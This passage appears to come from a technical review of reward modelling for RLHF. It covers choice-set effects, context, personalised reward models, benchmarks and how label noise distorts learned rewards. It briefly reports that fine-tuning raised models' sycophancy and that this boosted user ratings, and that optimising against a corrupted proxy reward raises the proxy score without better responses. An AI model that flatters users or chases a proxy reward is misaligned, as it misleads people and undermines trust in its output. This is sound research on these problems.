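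The problem is worse when people choose from more than two responses. Xu and colleagues proved how common a preference has to be for the fitted reward to favour it. In their model, a person wants one of two kinds of response on each occasion and is indifferent between responses of the same kind. If a share z of the sampled responses are of the kind usually wanted, and each question offers n responses, the person has to want that kind on more than this share of occasions:

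(z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

With two responses, this is 50% whatever z is, so ordinary pairwise training largely avoids the problem. With four responses, it is 66% when z is 0.8 and 73% when z is 0.95. As the language model gets better at writing what the person wants, the responses of that kind split the votes more, and the reward can more easily favour the wrong kind.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices in their example with one short response and three informative ones. The model did worse than chance at picking the preferred response, while a model trained on pairs was right in about 70% of test cases.

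Some methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer an idea that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100. The trained model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

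Choices from larger sets also contain information that choices between pairs lack. Suppose Ana likes three responses equally on average. Her choices split 50–50 in every pair, whether her liking for each response varies separately or two of them are near-copies that she likes more or less together. When she chooses from all three, she picks each a third of the time if her liking for each varies separately. If two are near-copies, she picks each of those a quarter of the time and the other response half the time. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard model of choice, choices from sets of three can reveal such correlations and choices between pairs can't. A reward model has to drop IIA to use this information.

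### Which context should count

Context can legitimately influence a choice. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgements of AI responses are non-basic. Ana may want a short answer on her phone and a full one at her desk, and she would stand by both preferences. Carla would probably not stand by preferring an answer because it was on the left.

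A developer should record both influences when fitting the model. When scoring a response, the model should account for the device Ana is using but ignore Carla's side preference, because a response doesn't have a side when the language model writes it.

Pitis and colleagues train reward models that take a description of the context as an input. They show that the error in a predicted margin is at most the sum of two parts:

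|true margin − predicted margin in the real context| + |predicted margin in the real context − predicted margin in the inferred context|

Suppose Ana is at her desk and prefers the full answer by a margin of 2. The model would predict 1.5 for the desk, but it wrongly infers that she is on her phone and predicts −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from the model's estimate of her preference at the desk and 2.5 from inferring the wrong context.

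To train and test such models, they built a dataset in which every preference reverses under another context. Their model chose correctly 98.5% of the time when given a sentence stating what mattered, and 51.1% of the time without it. The model can also use a profile inferred from a user's past choices. Its accuracy averaged 53% with no profile, 70% with a profile inferred from eight choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. But GPT-4 wrote the data and played the users, who had fixed profiles and were given no position bias or changes of mood. The results show that a model can use context when the choices reflect it cleanly, but it is harder to work out what a real person's eight choices reflect.

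*MiCRo* (2025) instead infers the context from the prompt, treating preferences as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. This could detect that Ana wants more detail about tax than about recipes, but it is less likely to detect that she is in a hurry.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates a person's lasting preferences from how much a feature matters in a given situation. A person may always care about safety, but a robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The method first learns "calibrated features", which adjust measurements such as distance to suit the situation. It learns each one by asking in which of two scenes the robot better respects that feature. It then learns the person's weights on the adjusted features from ordinary choices.

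In simulations, this method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, not counting the questions used to learn the features. In a study, 12 participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the unadjusted ones. Six shared a general view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six described five variations on it. A chatbot could treat length the same way, by learning that a user has a lasting dislike of wasted time that matters more on a phone. But the method requires features that people can understand and judge separately, which is harder for tone or helpfulness than for distance.

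Beliefs about the AI system are a harder case. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action partly by how well they expect the system to cope afterwards. For example, a fast road along a cliff is a good choice only for a skilled driver. The researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving safely and others a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to choose between faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

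Someone who expects a chatbot to invent details might likewise prefer its shorter answers. That preference is reasonable if the belief is true, but a reward model would learn it as a taste for brevity and keep applying it after the chatbot becomes reliable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of the system's current behaviour before they choose. Unlike Carla's preference for the left, such a belief can't simply be ignored when scoring, because the person may never have had occasion to choose what they would want if their belief were accurate.

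## Whether personalised reward models predict individual choices

To check whether a personalised reward model has learned anything useful, a developer can hide some of Ana's choices, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the hidden choices it predicts. This accuracy means little by itself, because a model fitted to anyone's choices will learn some things that most people like, such as answers that address the question, and so will predict many of Ana's choices.

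If a reward model fitted to one user, Ana, predicts her choices better than the shared model does, personalising has helped her. If it predicts them better than a model fitted to another user, Ben, it contains something specific to Ana. Ben's model is usually easier to beat than the shared model, because it includes Ben's own tastes and the chance errors from his few labels. Suppose Ana's model predicts 66% of her held-out choices, Ben's predicts 62% and the shared model predicts 67%. Ana's model reflects a real difference between her and Ben, but she would still be better off with the shared model.

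The hidden choices should also come from a later occasion, because a model that has learned how tiredness affected Ana's choices one evening will predict her other choices from that evening well.

### Splitting the weights into shared and personal parts

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran both comparisons on real people's choices. Their method uses the same weighted-features formula as LoRe but splits each user's weights in two:

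w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share w̄, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. Either part can be negative. The fit penalises the size of each part separately, and the penalty on δ_u pulls each user's model towards the shared one. Setting every δ_u to zero after fitting leaves only the shared model, so the change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributed.

The features come from Skywork, an existing reward model with eight billion parameters that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. One dataset was PRISM, with 1,029 users and a median of 15 hidden pairs each. The other was a sample from Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. The sample contained 200 users who had judged English responses, with a median of 225 pairs each.

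On Community Alignment, Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of the hidden choices, and the fitted model did 3.0 percentage points better. The shared part accounted for all of that gain. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On both datasets, a user's own model predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen user's model did.

Removing the penalty on δ_u made no difference, which suggests that too much shrinkage didn't cause this result. Looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't help either. The users also seem to have had a lot in common. When the researchers fitted one shared model to each half of a larger group of 941 users, the first half's model predicted 67.0% of the second half's hidden choices, and the second half's own model predicted 67.2%.

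Eldagla and colleagues then froze the features and the shared part and fitted only δ_u for 60 new users.

| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with shared part only | Accuracy after adapting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop in accuracy from adapting on five pairs is no larger than the variation between the three runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. But adapting lowered average accuracy at every size, even with 50 pairs.

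### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

In LoRe's published scores, personal weights had appeared to work much better than this. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with LoRe, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify the chosen response without learning anything about preferences.

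Accuracy on hidden pairs was about 98% with the fault and about 59% without it, which was no better than the original reward model. Testing on hidden pairs couldn't expose the fault because those pairs had the same brackets. LoRe's developers said in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published accuracies. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of the test choices.

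### What the planted preferences rule out

Finding no gain from personalisation could mean that people's tastes hardly differ, or that the method can't detect the differences. To find out which, the researchers added known preferences to the data and checked whether the method recovered them.

The first test used 60 invented users with conflicting tastes, and at least two of them disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the response pairs. A single model for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own model predicted 91%. The test also confirmed the drawback of LoRe's rule against negative weights. With only one shared feature, LoRe was at chance (51%), while the new method predicted 89% of choices.

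The second check used PRISM's real responses but replaced part of the users' preferences. Half of the users were assigned a preference for one direction in the 4,096 numbers, and the other half a preference against it, with a strength equal to half the typical difference between two responses. With 15 pairs per user, personal models predicted 88% of choices and the shared model predicted 57%.

So the method would probably have found a strong taste that divided PRISM's users into two groups. The researchers did not test any strength between zero and this one, so the method could have missed a weaker taste. They also built every planted preference from the same numbers that the model takes as input. If Skywork discards whatever distinguishes the answers Ana likes from those Ben likes, neither check would reveal it. This is plausible because Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights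 added nothing to the features of an ordinary reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues say that their result applies only to one reward model's features, one kind of personal model and two datasets, and does not show that people lack individual preferences. Even among the invented users, the method matched only about half to the direction planted for them.

The result on PRISM may also be due to the responses people had to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between responses written to express different values, such as religious or secular ones, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Standard training methods could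 not learn the opposite preferences from PRISM's responses, because people can't show that they prefer a religious answer when none of the options is religious.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. If the prompts were evenly split between the two main dimensions, each person's score on a dimension averages about seven choices, so someone picking at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1.

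Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to offer more varied options. They asked one model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, rather than sampling each response independently. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. Too little variety is therefore a less likely explanation for the lack of gain from personalisation on Community Alignment than for the same result on PRISM.

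### Two years after the original choices

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation by having 530 people from 52 countries return in September 2025 to judge language models trained partly on the choices they had made for PRISM in late 2023. It compared fine-tuned language models, so it tested the reward only indirectly, through the responses of models trained on it.

The personal model used personalised DPO. Each user has ten learned vectors, which the system puts in front of the prompt as if they were words. The vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, and only the weights belong to the user. Training minimises

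α × (DPO loss with the user's vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors)

where the generic vectors serve people the system doesn't know. The pooled model had ordinary DPO training on everyone's choices. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta. A further condition gave an untrained Llama model a written description of the user in its prompt.

Participants did not know which model was which. They first picked the best of four opening responses, then talked to all four models and rated the conversations out of 100.

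| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three-quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings came from training on the pooled choices. People rated it only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model, a difference that was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.035). The difference in first choices was not quite significant after the same correction (p = 0.054), and the models did not differ significantly when people ranked them after their conversations (p = 0.31).

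Still, a passing mood in 2023 could hardly produce a gain in 2025, so even a small advantage is interesting. But the personal and pooled models came from separate training runs with different losses, which might account for some of the 1.46 points. No one tested the personal model with another user's vectors or with the generic ones, which would have kept the model the same and changed only the information about the user.

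Length explains part of the advantage over the original model. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, so 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The observed odds ratios were 1.46 for the personal model and 1.31 for the pooled one. After adjusting for length, *PRISM-X* still found a significant advantage for the personal model over the original, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

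Fine-tuning also raised the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, as graded by GPT-5.4. Each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, with length and three other traits held constant. If that relationship is causal, the extra sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the ratings, nearly as much as the personal model's lead over the pooled one.

People's general wishes had barely changed, with 92% still endorsing their 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour. Just under half of participants made edits, usually small ones. But many such wishes are broad, so someone can still want polite, truthful answers while changing their mind about which of two such answers is better.

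Simulated users were a poor substitute for the participants. GPT-4o, playing each person, identified their favourite of the four models 40.1% of the time after reading their real conversations, and 32.3% of the time after having its own conversations. Guessing would give 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings agreed 68.8% of the time. The simulations recovered the broad order of the models almost perfectly, but the version that read the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the personal one. This is a serious problem for personalisation research, which often relies on simulated users and has to detect differences about as small as the one between those two models.

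### Reversing a user's past labels

A model that receives someone's past choices in its prompt can personalise only if it connects each label to the right response. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a simulated user's history without changing the text. They kept only swaps implying that the user would now prefer the other response in the test pair, so a model that used the labels properly would change its prediction every time. Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, 85.95% stayed the same.

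The models did use the histories, since including them raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97% on the simplest dataset. The researchers suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising questions the user had asked before. When the researchers told the same model to pay attention to the labels, the share of its predictions that changed rose from 7% to 9% on this dataset but fell from 21% to 8% on another.

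The 86% needs careful interpretation because the models could barely do the task. On new pairs from the simplest dataset, the same model was right only 53% of the time, so most of its correct predictions were probably luck, and there is no reason to expect lucky guesses to change when the labels do. The test helps explain why small models (half a billion and one billion parameters) failed to personalise from four past pairs, but it doesn't show that a larger model would also ignore the labels.

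The proposed remedy is a form of test-time training that writes the labels into the model's own weights. Let W be a matrix in one of the model's layers, and let k⁺ and k⁻ be the internal numbers that the layer feeds into W at the end of the chosen and rejected responses. For each past pair, the method updates

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η sets the size of the step and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes the reward. In the simplest version, with one such layer, the reward of a new response with internal numbers k changes by

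c × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

The sum runs over the past pairs, and c is a positive constant. A new response gains reward if it is more similar to the responses the user chose than to those they rejected.

Suppose there is one past pair and c is 1. Response A has a similarity of 0.8 to the chosen response and 0.2 to the rejected one, so its reward rises by 0.6. Response B has similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, so its reward falls by 0.4. The margin moves by 1 in favour of A, or by 1 in favour of B if the label is reversed. Whether the prediction changes depends on the margin before the update. With the reversed label, B ends up ahead if A led by 0.5, but A stays ahead if it led by 1.5.

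With this method, reversing the labels changed 77.81% of initially correct predictions. The half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the simplest dataset rose to 75.4%, compared with 69.6% for the meta reward modelling of Cai and colleagues. The method also had the highest accuracy on the other two datasets.

These users were all simulated. In two of the datasets, each user always prefers the response with the higher score on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. In the third, a fixed mixture of ten reward models determines the choices. The labels therefore contain no misclicks or changes of mind. With real people, a model that responds more strongly to labels will also respond more strongly to wrong ones. If four past pairs show the same difference between responses and one is mislabelled, the wrong label cancels a correct one and the reward moves half as far as it should.

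### Gains from longer reasoning about the user

*P-GenRM* reports larger gains on choices by real people. It covers 720 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The model takes in three of the user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a list of criteria, then scores new responses against them. It can also repeat this several times and average the scores, or do the same with the histories of similar users. The table compares versions with eight billion parameters.

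| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one scoring | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8 scorings from the user's own history | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| P-GenRM, 8 scorings from similar users' histories | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 from the user's own history and 8 from similar users' | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The fourth row is close to a comparison with another person's model. Replacing the user's own history with those of similar users cut accuracy by 6.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 on PRISM, so the user's own history clearly mattered to the predictions. But on PRISM, using similar users' histories was also less accurate than using the shared model. The 8.1 points therefore include the harm done by the substituted histories, and exaggerate the value of a person's own history. Compared with the shared model, a single scoring with the user's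 own history gained 2.1 points on PRISM.

Some of that gain may not come from personalisation. P-GenRM generates written reasoning before it scores, and was trained further to do so, while the Bradley–Terry model produces a score directly. Testing the same trained model without the user's history would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this. The benchmark also selects users and questions that suit personalisation, so gains would probably be smaller on ordinary conversations. Three other personalised reward models, including variational preference learning, did worse than the shared model on both datasets.

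Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also varied oddly with the number of past choices the model received. It was 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. *P-GenRM* argues that a consistent pattern takes at least three choices to see. It is hard to see why a third choice should add eight points and a fourth nothing, though the standard errors are about two points. With one or two choices, the personalised model did worse than the shared one, which resembles the loss Eldagla and colleagues found when adapting on five pairs.

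These results don't necessarily contradict Reward Basis Decomposition, which found no gain from personalisation. A model that reads a person's past conversations can use details that Skywork's features may leave out, such as a preference for specific song titles over general advice about music. People can also say what they want. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, adding people's own statements of how an AI should respond raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 62.4% to 64.2%.

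### A benchmark without choices

A high score on a personalisation benchmark can be less relevant to predicting individual choices than it sounds. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,830 questions, each posted by a different user on a question-and-answer website, along with that user's earlier questions. Each question comes with a list of things the person wanted covered. A language model extracted the list from the person's longer explanation, and human annotators checked it. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one response that met these requirements and one that avoided them.

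The people and their needs are real, but none of these people chose between the two responses. The best score in the main comparison was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on lifestyle questions without any information about the user. When it was given the person's requirements, it picked the intended response 98% to 99% of the time.

Ma and colleagues explain that personal requirements often overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. Annotators also rated the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general, at an average of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A score of 76% therefore mostly reflects judgement of general quality.

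Comparing the same models with and without user information is more useful. The researchers trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena choices and tested each on three groups of questions. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, adding the user's profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases, and the average change over all 15 was +2.1 points. With a three-billion-parameter base model, it lowered accuracy in 10 of the 15, and the average change was −1.3 points. The profile consists of the user's past questions, so even a consistent gain would show only that a model can guess what someone needs from what they have asked, not that it can learn their preferences from their choices.

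### Different tastes or too few votes

Rankings of whole models seem to offer stronger evidence that people differ. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. They correlated each person's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes, leaving out models the person had never judged. The correlation averaged 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking does not reflect most people's preferences, and suggest that Bradley–Terry scores capture individual differences that Elo averages out.

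But both sets of rankings came from the same votes. If people had tastes unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should have been near zero too.

A likelier explanation is that the Bradley–Terry model works poorly with so few votes. The users submitted an average of 59 queries each. With one vote per query, a typical user judged each of the 20 models about six times, and someone with 25 votes judged each only two or three times. A model that won its only comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score, just as Ana's weight has no finite estimate when all ten of her choices are concise. It can therefore rank above a model that won nine out of ten. In the Elo system, one vote moves a rating by at most 32 points, so a single lucky win has much less effect.

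Even the correlation of 0.43 could be largely due to chance. Suppose everyone has exactly the same tastes, and the models' true Bradley–Terry scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, equivalent to about 100 Elo points. If a user judges each model n times against opponents of similar strength, the variance of the error in each estimated score is at least about 4/n. The expected correlation between one person's estimated scores and the true ones is then roughly

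√(0.36 / (0.36 + 4/n))

Under these assumptions, if everyone had identical tastes, the expected correlation between a person's measured preferences and the overall ranking would be 0.59 for someone with 59 votes and 0.43 for someone with 25, not far above the correlation observed. If the 59-vote figure held for everyone, an observed correlation of 0.43 would imply a true correlation of about 0.43/0.59 = 0.73. People's tastes would then differ, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

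Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their questions. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, this reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. If users' rankings were pure noise, their questions shouldn't help to predict them. But the researchers tested the networks on only 18 users and chose each network's design to minimise the error on those same 18, so the improvement is probably overstated. People who ask different questions may also favour different language models without having different tastes, since one model may be better at programming and another at stories.

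A more direct check would split each person's votes at random and rank the models separately from each half. If a person's two rankings agree with each other no better than with other people's rankings, there is no evidence of a personal ranking to learn. With 25 votes per person, each half would contain only 12 or 13 votes for 20 models, so the check would need people who had voted far more often.

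## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Ana's data can contain wrong labels, from slips or software faults, even when her preferences are clear. If the errors are unrelated to the responses' content, a reward model mostly learns a weaker version of her preferences. If they favour one kind of response, it can learn the opposite of what she wants, even with fewer wrong labels.

### Random flips

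Suppose Ana chooses A over B with probability P, and each label flips with probability ε. The data show A as the winner if she chose A and the label didn't flip, or if she chose B and it did:

observed share for A = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

When ε is 0.2, a 90% preference for A appears as 74% in the labels, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still comes out ahead, because the formula moves every share towards 50% without crossing it as long as ε is below 0.5.

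| True share choosing A | Observed share when 20% of labels flip | True margin | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Large margins shrink the most, because the observed share can't exceed 80%, so the learned margin can't exceed 1.39. The order of several responses also stays the same if every pair is equally likely to appear, since random flips move every response's average share of wins towards 50% by the same factor.

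With β at 0.25, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 6,600, and a margin of 1.05 multiplies them by 66. With the smaller margin, the language model follows Ana's preference less closely but still shifts toward the answer she prefers. A lower β would make up much of the difference.

Random flips are more serious when labels are scarce. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped, finding out which response Ana prefers takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Suppose she prefers concise responses 80% of the time and gives 15 labels. The probability that most of her labels favour long responses is 0.4% without flips and 7% with a flip rate of 20%.

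Experiments on pooled data broadly agree with the formula. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that reward models' accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels had been flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates from 18.3 to 8.6 percentage points, presumably because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips made it less so.

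*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all random. Since a random label is right about half the time, randomizing half the labels is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of them. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74% unless all the labels were random, probably because the better response is clearer for those questions.

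Wrong labels can harm the trained language model's responses more than you would expect from these accuracies. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO models trained with some labels flipped against one trained on the original labels. As the share of flipped labels rose in three steps, the win rate against the original model fell to 46%, 42% and 35%, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

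### Errors that favour one kind of response

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a more general formula that allows for different error rates in each direction. If μ is the chance that a choice of A goes into the data as B, and ν is the chance of the opposite error, then

observed share for A = (1 − μ − ν)P + ν

Suppose Ana chooses the shorter response 60% of the time, but 30% of those choices are recorded as choices of the longer one, while her choices of the longer response are always recorded correctly. The observed share for the shorter response is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the margin changes from +0.41 to −0.32 and the ranking reverses. Any preference for the shorter response between 50% and 71% would also reverse.

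Only 18% of the labels are wrong in this example. If the same number of errors had occurred at random, the shorter response would still have come first, with 56% of the labels. Lopsided errors could arise if Ana skims and mistakes length for thoroughness, or if a developer fills gaps in her record with labels from an AI judge that favours long answers.

More labels don't help, because with 1,000 the estimate would still fall within about three points of 42%. The errors also can't be detected from the labels, since someone who really chose the longer response 58% of the time would produce the same data. *CleanRM* points out that error rates that vary between examples generally can't be recovered from the noisy labels alone, so a developer needs at least a few labels known to be right.

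Optimisation can amplify even a slight bias. In an illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters' temporary condition shifts a preference from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward margin. With β at 0.25, a language model that gave both kinds of response equally often before optimisation would give the favoured kind 62% of the time afterwards.

### Swapping labels in a real dataset

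The formulas assume that the reward model can match every choice rate exactly. Wu, whose study of choice blindness used the same kind of data, tested real networks by training reward models on deliberately swapped labels. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between AI responses, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The two models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with two billion.

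DeBERTa's average margin on the test pairs halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. The random-flip formula predicts that a small margin will halve at 25% and a large one sooner. DeBERTa's result fits this prediction but Gemma's doesn't, so a model's size or how far its training has progressed must also matter.

Accuracy was a much weaker sign of the problem. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, which left it at chance.

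Individual rankings changed more than overall accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have occurred between any two training runs. Still, a user who cares mainly about the affected pairs could get noticeably worse rewards even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

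Wu compared several models trained on swapped labels with several trained on the originals, and found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption. Developers seldom have a clean set of labels for such a comparison. They could watch the average margin instead, but a small margin might equally mean that people's preferences are weak.

Random errors also made the reward depend more on length. The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, the labels contained no information about preferences, yet the rank correlation with length was 0.39. The formula for random flips can't explain this. Networks seem to have default tendencies, which become more visible as the labels provide less evidence.

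### Close pairs and clear ones

Wu also swapped 30% of labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models and changed DeBERTa's ranking of 40% of test pairs. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed its ranking of 23%. Wu concludes that realistic errors do more damage than random ones, because people are more likely to make mistakes when the two options are close.

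A simple model predicts the opposite. Suppose the reward is a weight multiplied by a single measure of quality. Reversing a label then changes the gradient on the weight by the difference in quality between the two responses, so an error on a pair that differs by 3 does ten times as much harm as one on a pair that differs by 0.3.

Evidence from the same dataset also suggests that close pairs have little influence. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted HH-RLHF pairs by margin and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on pairs with margins near zero did about as well as guessing. Large networks may treat close pairs differently from a weighted sum, but Wu doesn't say how the margins used to select pairs were calculated. Wu's result needs replicating before developers conclude that errors on close pairs matter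 most.

### Picking the best of 64 responses

Wu used best-of-N to test whether corrupted rewards lead to worse responses. This method generates N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses.

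When the chooser had also learned from the original labels, the judge's score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so the chooser did no better than picking at random. Yet every corrupted model's own score kept rising with N.

The rise in proxy reward is inevitable, because the highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, even if the numbers measure nothing. A developer who watches only the proxy reward will therefore see it rise whether or not the responses improve. The judge in this test was itself a reward model with an accuracy of about two-thirds, so the results measure agreement with that model, and people might have judged the responses differently.

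### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Wu's swaps came on top of whatever errors HH-RLHF already contained. Researchers have estimated those errors in several ways, with quite different results.

The simplest way to estimate how many labels are wrong is to compare people's answers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. That implies an error rate of about 24% for each group if both made independent errors equally often, or 37% for the workers if the researchers were always right. Wu interprets the same figure as only 10–15% noise. The 50 participants in Wu's own study agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 32% if errors were again independent and equally common in both groups.

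Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. The average margin contradicted the label in about 25% of training pairs. GPT-4's labels gave some support to this measure. They matched the original labels for 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 54.4% for pairs with margins near zero and 95.6% for those with the highest margins.

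*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in HH-RLHF against eight existing reward models. These models had high RewardBench scores and were less likely to have learned errors from HH-RLHF itself. None of the eight agreed with the label in 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the pairs about harmlessness and 21% of those about helpfulness.

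*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied Cleanlab to five datasets. Cleanlab is a program that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that may be wrong.

| Dataset | What people or AI raters recorded | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness score | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score | 6.1% |
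| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Which of two Reddit comments readers preferred | 47.8% |

The two high figures are probably due more to the method than to careless labelling. Pan and colleagues' method scores each response separately, and their count of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs. But whether a response won depends also on the response it was compared with, so nobody could reliably tell from one response alone. A program that tries to will flag many correct labels. The low figures are for datasets that score each response, where checking responses separately makes more sense.

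### Whether disagreement is error

These methods infer mistakes by counting conflicts between a label and another judgement, but conflicts can arise without any error. Even a perfect reward model will contradict some correctly recorded choices, because people don't always pick their usual favourite.

Yeh and colleagues asked three annotators to judge 160 of the pairs again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Some original labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys.

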